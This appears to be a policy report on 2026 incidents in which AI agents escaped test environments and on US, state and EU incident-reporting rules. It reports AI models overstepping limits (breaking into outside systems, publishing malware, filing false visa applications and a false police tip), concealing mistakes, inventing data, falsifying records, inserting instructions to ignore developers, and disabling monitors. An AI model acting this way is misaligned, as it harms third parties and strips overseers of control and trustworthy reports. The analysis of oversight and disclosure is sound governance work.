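According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and suggested it might be the last such warning. Since the incident, OpenAI has strengthened its barriers and also changed its monitoring and decision-making.

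OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the company's first response, a temporary slowdown that included a two-week pause in some training. The incident prompted the slowdown, along with early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. In September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing this kind of training on any frontier model. A month later, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the barriers before it resumed frontier training.

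On 18 November OpenAI brought its safeguards together in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises it, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the new system for stopping models. The table compares the July response with these arrangements and with the rules in OpenAI's August report.

| | In July | What OpenAI has since described |
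|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Monitoring of models' reasoning focused on internal coding tools, with less attention to research | Monitors cover all activity by frontier research models |
| A model reaches the internet | Agents had access from 8 July; OpenAI noticed a problem on 19 July | Security staff get an alert, and the work pauses automatically |
| Staff aren't sure an alert is serious | In June, on-call staff advised letting the test continue | For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm |
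| Stopping | Began 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert | Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision |
| The stopping system fails | No central system for research work | Output from frontier research models stops |

The 35 seconds and the five and a half hours are not directly comparable, because the 35 seconds are counted only from when someone has decided to act. OpenAI's August plan also aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and gave them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If everything works as planned, a serious problem could therefore last about an hour after detection. That would still be a big improvement, and stopping the machines would take up almost none of the hour.

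The 30-minute rule is valuable because, when people are unsure, someone now has to show that the activity isn't serious enough to stop the test, whereas in June someone had to conclude that it was. Staff could still make the same mistake by deciding that odd behaviour is just part of the test. The automatic pause is the stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on their judgement. If it had worked on 8 July, it would have stopped the agents about three days before they entered Hugging Face's systems.

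OpenAI says the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, but it is easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened. Better evidence comes from September, when monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. In July, it restarted its tests two days after finding that the server had been compromised. The comparison between the two incidents would be more informative if OpenAI published how long the model had access in September.

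OpenAI has also given employees a way to flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure. Disagreements about whether to publish go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders. A member of the team that saw the agents' messages in May could now ask OpenAI to publish them, but OpenAI could still refuse.

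## Voluntary reporting in the United States

No federal law specifically requires AI developers to report incidents in which a model acts outside its limits. Most of what the public knows about such incidents since July 2026 comes from voluntary disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. But outsiders publicised one of OpenAI's incidents before the company did, and Anthropic missed one of its own when it first searched its records. The federal government has responded with advice, warnings and a reporting process that officials are still designing.

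### OpenAI's disclosure process

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

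OpenAI announced its new process on 16 September, along with six incidents that Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- An unreleased model inserted instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including instructions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
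- A model searched for other people's leaked access keys, and made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones.
- On two occasions, models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal server, apparently the same behaviour that preceded the July intrusion into Hugging Face.
- Agents uploaded a workbook to public sites despite instructions to use only local files.

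Most of the incidents OpenAI disclosed had no obvious outside victim, so the public would probably never have heard of them otherwise. A law that covered only serious harm would have missed nearly all of them. Revealing such incidents is the main advantage of voluntary disclosure.

Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks.

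| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

Six business days means at least eight calendar days, and twelve means at least sixteen. Those are reasonable targets for a company that wants to check its facts. The third track is the weak point because it has no set number of days and covers the cases in which outsiders are most likely to need information. OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it doesn't have to. In July it told the public about Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, which is much faster than its process now requires.

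The targets also don't cover the time before an employee flags a case. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, and the public learned of it about eleven months later.

Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* qualifies a similar claim by the company, noting that OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice with its own reporting rules. However, reports under the code go to officials rather than the public, and a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories. OpenAI is therefore right that there is a gap for misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm.

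### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public library that supplies most Python programs, and 15 systems installed it.

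An outside partner had built all the tests and mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

The July search was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

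This automated search resembles hospital studies in which researchers checked case notes for harm that staff had not reported. Its scale is impressive, but it relied on one company's model to review the conduct of its own models. Anthropic also tested a separate monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. People would need to check a random sample by hand to estimate how many incidents an automated search misses.

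On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic regretted making such strong claims based on what Claude had written, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It could have published the facts first and its conclusions later, as aviation investigators do, without delaying the announcement.

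Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, on better terms than OpenAI gave its outside investigators. The initial period is eight weeks rather than a few days. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The report covers behaviour that the company considers significantly less severe. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

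Two weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. This was the institute's standard practice then but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had published its own account on 4 August.

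### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide through the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved cases. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

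The police's complaint combines two delays with different causes, and there is a third before the public hears anything.

| Delay | What usually causes it | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to detection | Nobody is looking at the logs | Live monitoring and regular searches |
| From detection to notice | Lawyers and managers are deciding what to say, or nobody knows whom to call | A deadline and a list of contacts |
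| From notice to publication | The company is checking facts, or the victim needs time to make repairs | A publication target such as OpenAI's |

The police would have waited equally long if Anthropic had found the tip on 20 July and spent ten weeks discussing whether to tell them, or if it had found the tip on 28 September and called within days. The first case would be a scandal. In the second, Anthropic's monitoring would have been poor, but its conduct after finding the tip would have been fine.

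The second possibility looks more likely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that transcript reviews later revealed the pattern, and that Anthropic notified officials in early October. If so, the third delay was about a week at most, since Anthropic published on 9 October. Every disclosure should give the dates of the event, detection, notification and publication, so that people don't have to work out the delays themselves.

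The other incidents with known dates show much the same pattern.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Developer found out | Affected party heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip in Philadelphia | July | By early October | Early October | 9 October |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |

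In the first and last cases, and probably in Philadelphia too, most of the time passed before the developer knew anything had happened. Even a strict deadline that starts at detection would have made little difference. It could make things worse if companies responded by looking less hard for incidents, as carmakers can under the US crash-reporting order.

How quickly an incident should be reported also depends on who needs the information. Detectives who took the tip seriously might have wasted the first few days on it, so a notice in October was nearly useless to them. Other police departments with similar forms could still learn something from a report that came months later.

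### Sharing among companies

Companies can also tell each other things they don't want to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 exists for this purpose, but the Forum has published no details of what the agreement has achieved. The Forum could publish how many notices members sent, how quickly they sent them, and how many led another company to change something, without revealing what the notices said.

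The evidence that public disclosure helps is much better. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find three incidents in nine days, and details that OpenAI later published helped Anthropic build a simulation based partly on the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing them publicly. Anthropic now also asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved, a check that would have helped with the apparently impossible tasks in OpenAI's July test.

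Anthropic then built tests from its own incidents. One was a faulty hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in this test roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time, which is still far too high. Anthropic is cautious about how well such simulations predict real-world behavior. But incident reports should lead to new tests, and here they did within about two months.

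Both companies belong to the Forum, so a private notice could in principle have had the same effect, but it would not have reached the many testers, universities and smaller developers outside the Forum who run similar evaluations.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published advice on handling these incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The title is confusing because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but US agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains, an executive order of 29 September required this change in wording but did not change the legal definition. NIST's testing centre, called CAISI in OpenAI's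 June blueprint, is therefore now CAISSI. The guidance's term "SI agent" includes the water company's agent, which only reads sensors and writes summaries.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls<br>2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
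| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It highlights models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards, which fits the summer's incidents well.

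Much of the first stage addresses what went wrong in the summer. Its practices include giving agents only the access they need, confining communication between agents to intended channels, stating the limits of each task clearly, and assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their environment. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test, and a single mistake defeated it. The seventh practice would have helped OpenAI, which in July restarted its tests too early.

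The guidance recommends drills for staff, outside auditors and a channel for affected third parties to report problems. It also advises organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents, leaving common scores to future work. Until common scores exist, two companies could follow the guidance and still score the same event differently.

### Were the visa applications an incident?

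The guidance defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. These limits, which can be policies, controls or security measures, must be intended to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become an incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

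*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real visa application on the State Department's website and submitted it there. In May and August, it filed 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

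| Part of the definition | Do the visa applications meet it? |
|---|---|
| An agent acted | Yes |
| Nobody instructed the action | Yes, because the task was to complete a practice copy |
| The action compromised an explicit or implicit limit | Yes, since using a practice copy implies staying off the real site |
| The action was significant | Probably, though a company could dispute it |

Without the word "implicit", a developer could escape the definition by never writing down that the model must stay off the real site.

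Whether an action is "significant" is harder to decide. Filing false applications with a government seems significant even if nobody processes them, and under the guidance an incident "may or may not affect an external party". But in a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts". A company could argue that 20 unprocessed forms had no such impact and so did not need to be reported. The guidance is the fuller text and should take priority, but the agencies ought to make the two descriptions consistent before somebody relies on the difference.

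The event would have been a near-miss if a filter had stopped the model after it opened the real form but before it pressed submit. The same filter would probably have revealed the problem in May, when, according to EconoTimes, the model filed only one application. It filed the other 19 in August, so Anthropic would have had at least two months to prevent them.

The number of incidents is also unclear. One faulty test produced 20 filings in two separate months, which could reasonably count as one, two or 20 incidents. The guidance's definition allows one occurrence to involve several agents but doesn't explain where one occurrence ends and the next begins.

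The water company's chlorine error in March would be a control incident, even though the engineer caught it in time. The agent's task was to read sensors and write summaries, and the guidance lists unauthorised control of physical equipment as an example of one. The definition excludes a model that helps a user make a pathogen, because the model is following instructions. It also excludes an agent that an attacker has hijacked with hidden commands. Both are at least as dangerous as a false visa application, so a reporting system built only on this definition would miss some of the worst events.

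### The White House's demands

The guidance was one of several federal actions on AI within a few weeks. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration unveiled the executive order on terminology and a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. On 4 October President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

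After Anthropic published its report on 9 October, the task force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the warning included no specific penalty. This is a slightly odd response to a company that had just reported its own incidents, and other companies might conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

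The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, as first reported by Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took charge of designing a process for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

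Michael's process could be broader than the October guidance, under which a jailbreak would not be a control incident because someone instructs the model. That is sensible, but companies will need to know which definition applies to which channel and how many hours or days "immediately" allows.

The accord now includes deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who should check them. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six.

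### What is in force

In early December 2026, companies had several sets of federal expectations to consider but no general federal duty to report AI incidents.

| Measure | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| October guidance | Published on 16 October | Voluntary |
| Demand for immediate disclosure | Issued in October | No new rule behind it |
| Task force's reporting process | In development | None yet |
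| White House accord | Signed on 29 September | None, though Trump called it "morally binding" |
| Safety teams and outside auditors | Due by 31 December | A commitment by six companies |
| Federal rule on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure | Awaiting White House review on 10 November | Mandatory once it takes effect |

The rule in the last row shows how slowly federal duties can take effect. Congress passed the law behind it in 2022. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that more than four years later, CISA was still relying on voluntary reports and had just expanded the form for them. If Congress passed an AI reporting law and left the details to an agency, the voluntary arrangements might have to last for years.

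Even though reporting is voluntary, a company can't safely ignore the White House. A company that remembers the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June may well treat the task force's demand as an order. This pressure might produce faster reports, but a company can't easily plan for it, and the public can't check whether officials are treating all companies alike.

### Companies choose what to reveal

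Fischer and Presta (2026) object in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. The wiki episode supports their objection, since OpenAI published its disclosure process only after outsiders had publicised an incident it had not disclosed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events and should be expanded.

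Even an honest company makes choices that affect what the public learns. In September, Anthropic searched for cases as severe as the four it knew about, and the public heard about the visa applications a month later. In October, it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, but withholding the names makes the report harder to check. A regulator could receive the names in confidence and warn other agencies that use the same software.

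Voluntary disclosure also makes companies hard to compare. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents. A rival that searched none would have nothing to disclose and could look safer. Hospitals with honest staff and carmakers with good data links can likewise look less safe because they report more incidents. Companies that publish incidents should therefore also publish how much they searched. Journalists should be suspicious of companies that have never reported anything.

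These are good arguments for a legal minimum, but not for replacing voluntary reports. OpenAI's list from September includes several behaviours that a legislature would struggle to define, such as inventing historical data during training. The law could require companies to report the clear cases, such as unauthorised access to someone else's systems, and let them decide whether to publish the others.

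### The legal risks of candour

A company that describes its failures in detail also helps anyone who wants to sue it. This objection is in tension with the first, because stronger legal consequences could make companies less willing to disclose.

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that AI companies should be liable for what their systems do. If current law does fall short of this, companies face less legal risk from reporting incidents voluntarily than their lawyers may suggest. But if legislators strengthen liability, as Weil wants, they should also consider how courts may use voluntary reports.

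The law can protect a voluntary report without excusing the harm it describes. Suppose detectives had believed the false tip and arrested an innocent man. He should be able to sue Anthropic, using its logs and the police's records as evidence. A court could still exclude Anthropic's voluntary report, much as US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Anthropic would then gain nothing by staying silent, and the man would lose very little.

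The task force may be moving some way towards this. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by the software company Emergent, reports that the task force urged federal agencies in mid-November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The post is inconsistent about the date of the meeting, so its details need confirming. If it is right, the administration has largely replaced October's threat with an incentive, and the FAA's experience with pilots suggests that an incentive is more likely to work.

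Such a promise would still cover only part of the risk. Federal agencies can hold back their own enforcement, but they can't stop state officials or private citizens from suing. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, within days of the reported meeting. The promise would also last only 12 months, and a company's lawyers might reasonably ask what will happen after that. Pilots have been able to rely on the FAA's promise for about 50 years.

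### Little help for victims

The October guidance mainly addresses organisations whose agents cause incidents. It tells them to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for receiving reports. This should help an organisation that already suspects a particular developer, but most of the summer's victims had no reason to suspect one. Hugging Face thought it was dealing with an unknown attacker, and the Philadelphia police thought they had received spam.

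NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. Its list of future work includes sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The Philadelphia police, who only had a form on a public website, were not developers, deployers or users of the model.

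Organisations like this need only a page or two of advice. It could explain what an agent's activity tends to look like, which logs to keep, and whom to call when the source is unknown. Developers could help by having their test agents identify themselves to the websites they visit and give a staffed telephone number, which the police could have called in July.

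## Legal duties to report in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union go further than US federal law by requiring AI developers to report some incidents to a government. Legislators in all three were thinking mainly of deaths, serious injuries and very large losses. The July attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. Only the EU's rules clearly cover such an attack, and lawyers disagree about whether those rules apply to a model that is still being tested.

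California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

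The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies how many days they have. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it.

### The three sets of rules

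| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic institutions are exempt | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
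| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or enormous losses | California's definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
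| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, as in California | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests, but officials can share reports within government | The office can pass reports on | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
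| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Near-misses | Only some cases of deception by a model | As in California | No general duty |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Disputed for unreleased models |

An operation is one arithmetic step in training, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion of them. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, so its rules cover more models. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based in California, so it may apply to companies elsewhere.

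New York's shorter deadline is the main practical difference between the two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that developers can amend a report if they learn more later, which California also allows. A company therefore has little reason to delay reporting until it fully understands an incident. California's 15 days looks generous for a first report that needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

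Under SB 53, a developer whose frontier model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft until it results in death or bodily injury. This is an odd gap, because the thief can use the model from the first day. Gomez and colleagues list the theft of dangerous weights among the events that other countries should be alerted to at once, and the EU's code would require a report within five days. Legislators could have used the slightly wider definition in SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers, which also covers property damage from such a theft.

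The fines also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. The fine may not deter large companies much either. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

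Developers of hosted and open-weight models have the same duty to report incidents in California, but the deadline runs from when they discover an incident. A developer who releases weights and never looks at how people use them will discover very few. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

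SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that opts in and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law, so the state could in principle make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that choose it. The October guidance probably wouldn't qualify as it stands, because it lets organisations set their own criteria for incidents.

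Developers may also have to disclose an AI incident under older laws. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that companies listed on US stock markets must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notices when certain personal data leaks. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

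### Why California had no report of the July attack

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a spokesperson for the office later defended this reading, saying the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

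SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. The law draws on this definition in describing its four kinds of critical safety incident.

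| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the July attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, since the damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was physically hurt |
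| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The last kind excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion doesn't clearly apply. Wijk and colleagues later found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts. But OpenAI could argue that the false entries never reached its monitors, or that attacking a website to cheat on a test doesn't demonstrate a greater risk of mass death.

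I think Snow's answer was defensible given what the public knew at the time. But it came about two weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports, and the state could usefully have reconsidered it after that. The developer makes the first judgement about whether a model's deception is serious enough to report, and it has an interest in deciding that it isn't. If the developer doesn't report, officials may never see the evidence they would need to disagree.

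A later discovery might fit the definition better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The agents were in ordinary internal use, so OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exclusion for evaluations. It would still be debatable whether the agents had used deception and how much they had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

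State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Two weeks later OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

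Had New York's law been in force, it would have led to the same result as California's because it uses the same definition. The original RAISE Act would not have improved on that result. It tied safety incidents to death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

### What the EU's rules required

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the EU's code counts major cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights, as serious incidents. An attack in which hundreds of agents entered another company's systems and reached five customer datasets clearly qualifies, even if nobody was injured.

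On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. If the EU rules applied, it had until 25 July to send the AI Office a first report. New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August, if the attack had been reportable there. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have made the news public sooner.

The EU's deadline could have mattered more for the warning on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents had taken over an internal server. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by Friday 10 July, the day before agents began entering Hugging Face's systems. An official who read the report that afternoon could have asked why the tests had resumed. But a report filed on the deadline would have left officials only a day to act, and it's debatable whether a breach confined to the developer's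 own network is serious enough to count.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Such notices go to officials, so outsiders can't easily compare them with what OpenAI told the public.

The AI Act also sets separate deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run water supplies. The law firm Freshfields lists these as 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The company can send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. These rules might cover the water company's agent, though its owner would argue that an agent meant only to read sensors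 isn't high-risk.

### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that some lawyers think the Act does not cover such testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that was responsible for most of the July attack.

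There are at least three replies to this:

- GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If OpenAI had already released it in the EU, the exclusion wouldn't protect that part of the activity, even though it was only about 5% of the total.
- The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to run a sealed test, but from 8 July its agents were on the real internet.
- The code's signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release.

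None of these arguments is conclusive. The Commission would have to argue that a test's actual conditions matter more than its planned ones, and a voluntary code can't widen the law behind it. The argument from GPT-5.6 Sol seems the strongest legally, but it depends on the model's release, which has little to do with the danger, because an unreleased model can break into a company just as easily. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, and the EU could amend the Act to limit it to those.

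The Commission may soon have to take a position. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. These powers could give it much better evidence than a company's notice would, unless the exemption blocks their use.

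### California sued under other laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could sue OpenAI whether or not the incident was reportable. His lawsuit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety while ignoring warning signs, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

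The complaint gives the best available indication of how much voluntary disclosure leaves out. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, roughly a third. Some of the others may have been trivial, and the two counts may define an incident differently. Still, a state with the power to demand answers apparently learned of dozens of incidents that neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's own disclosures had revealed.

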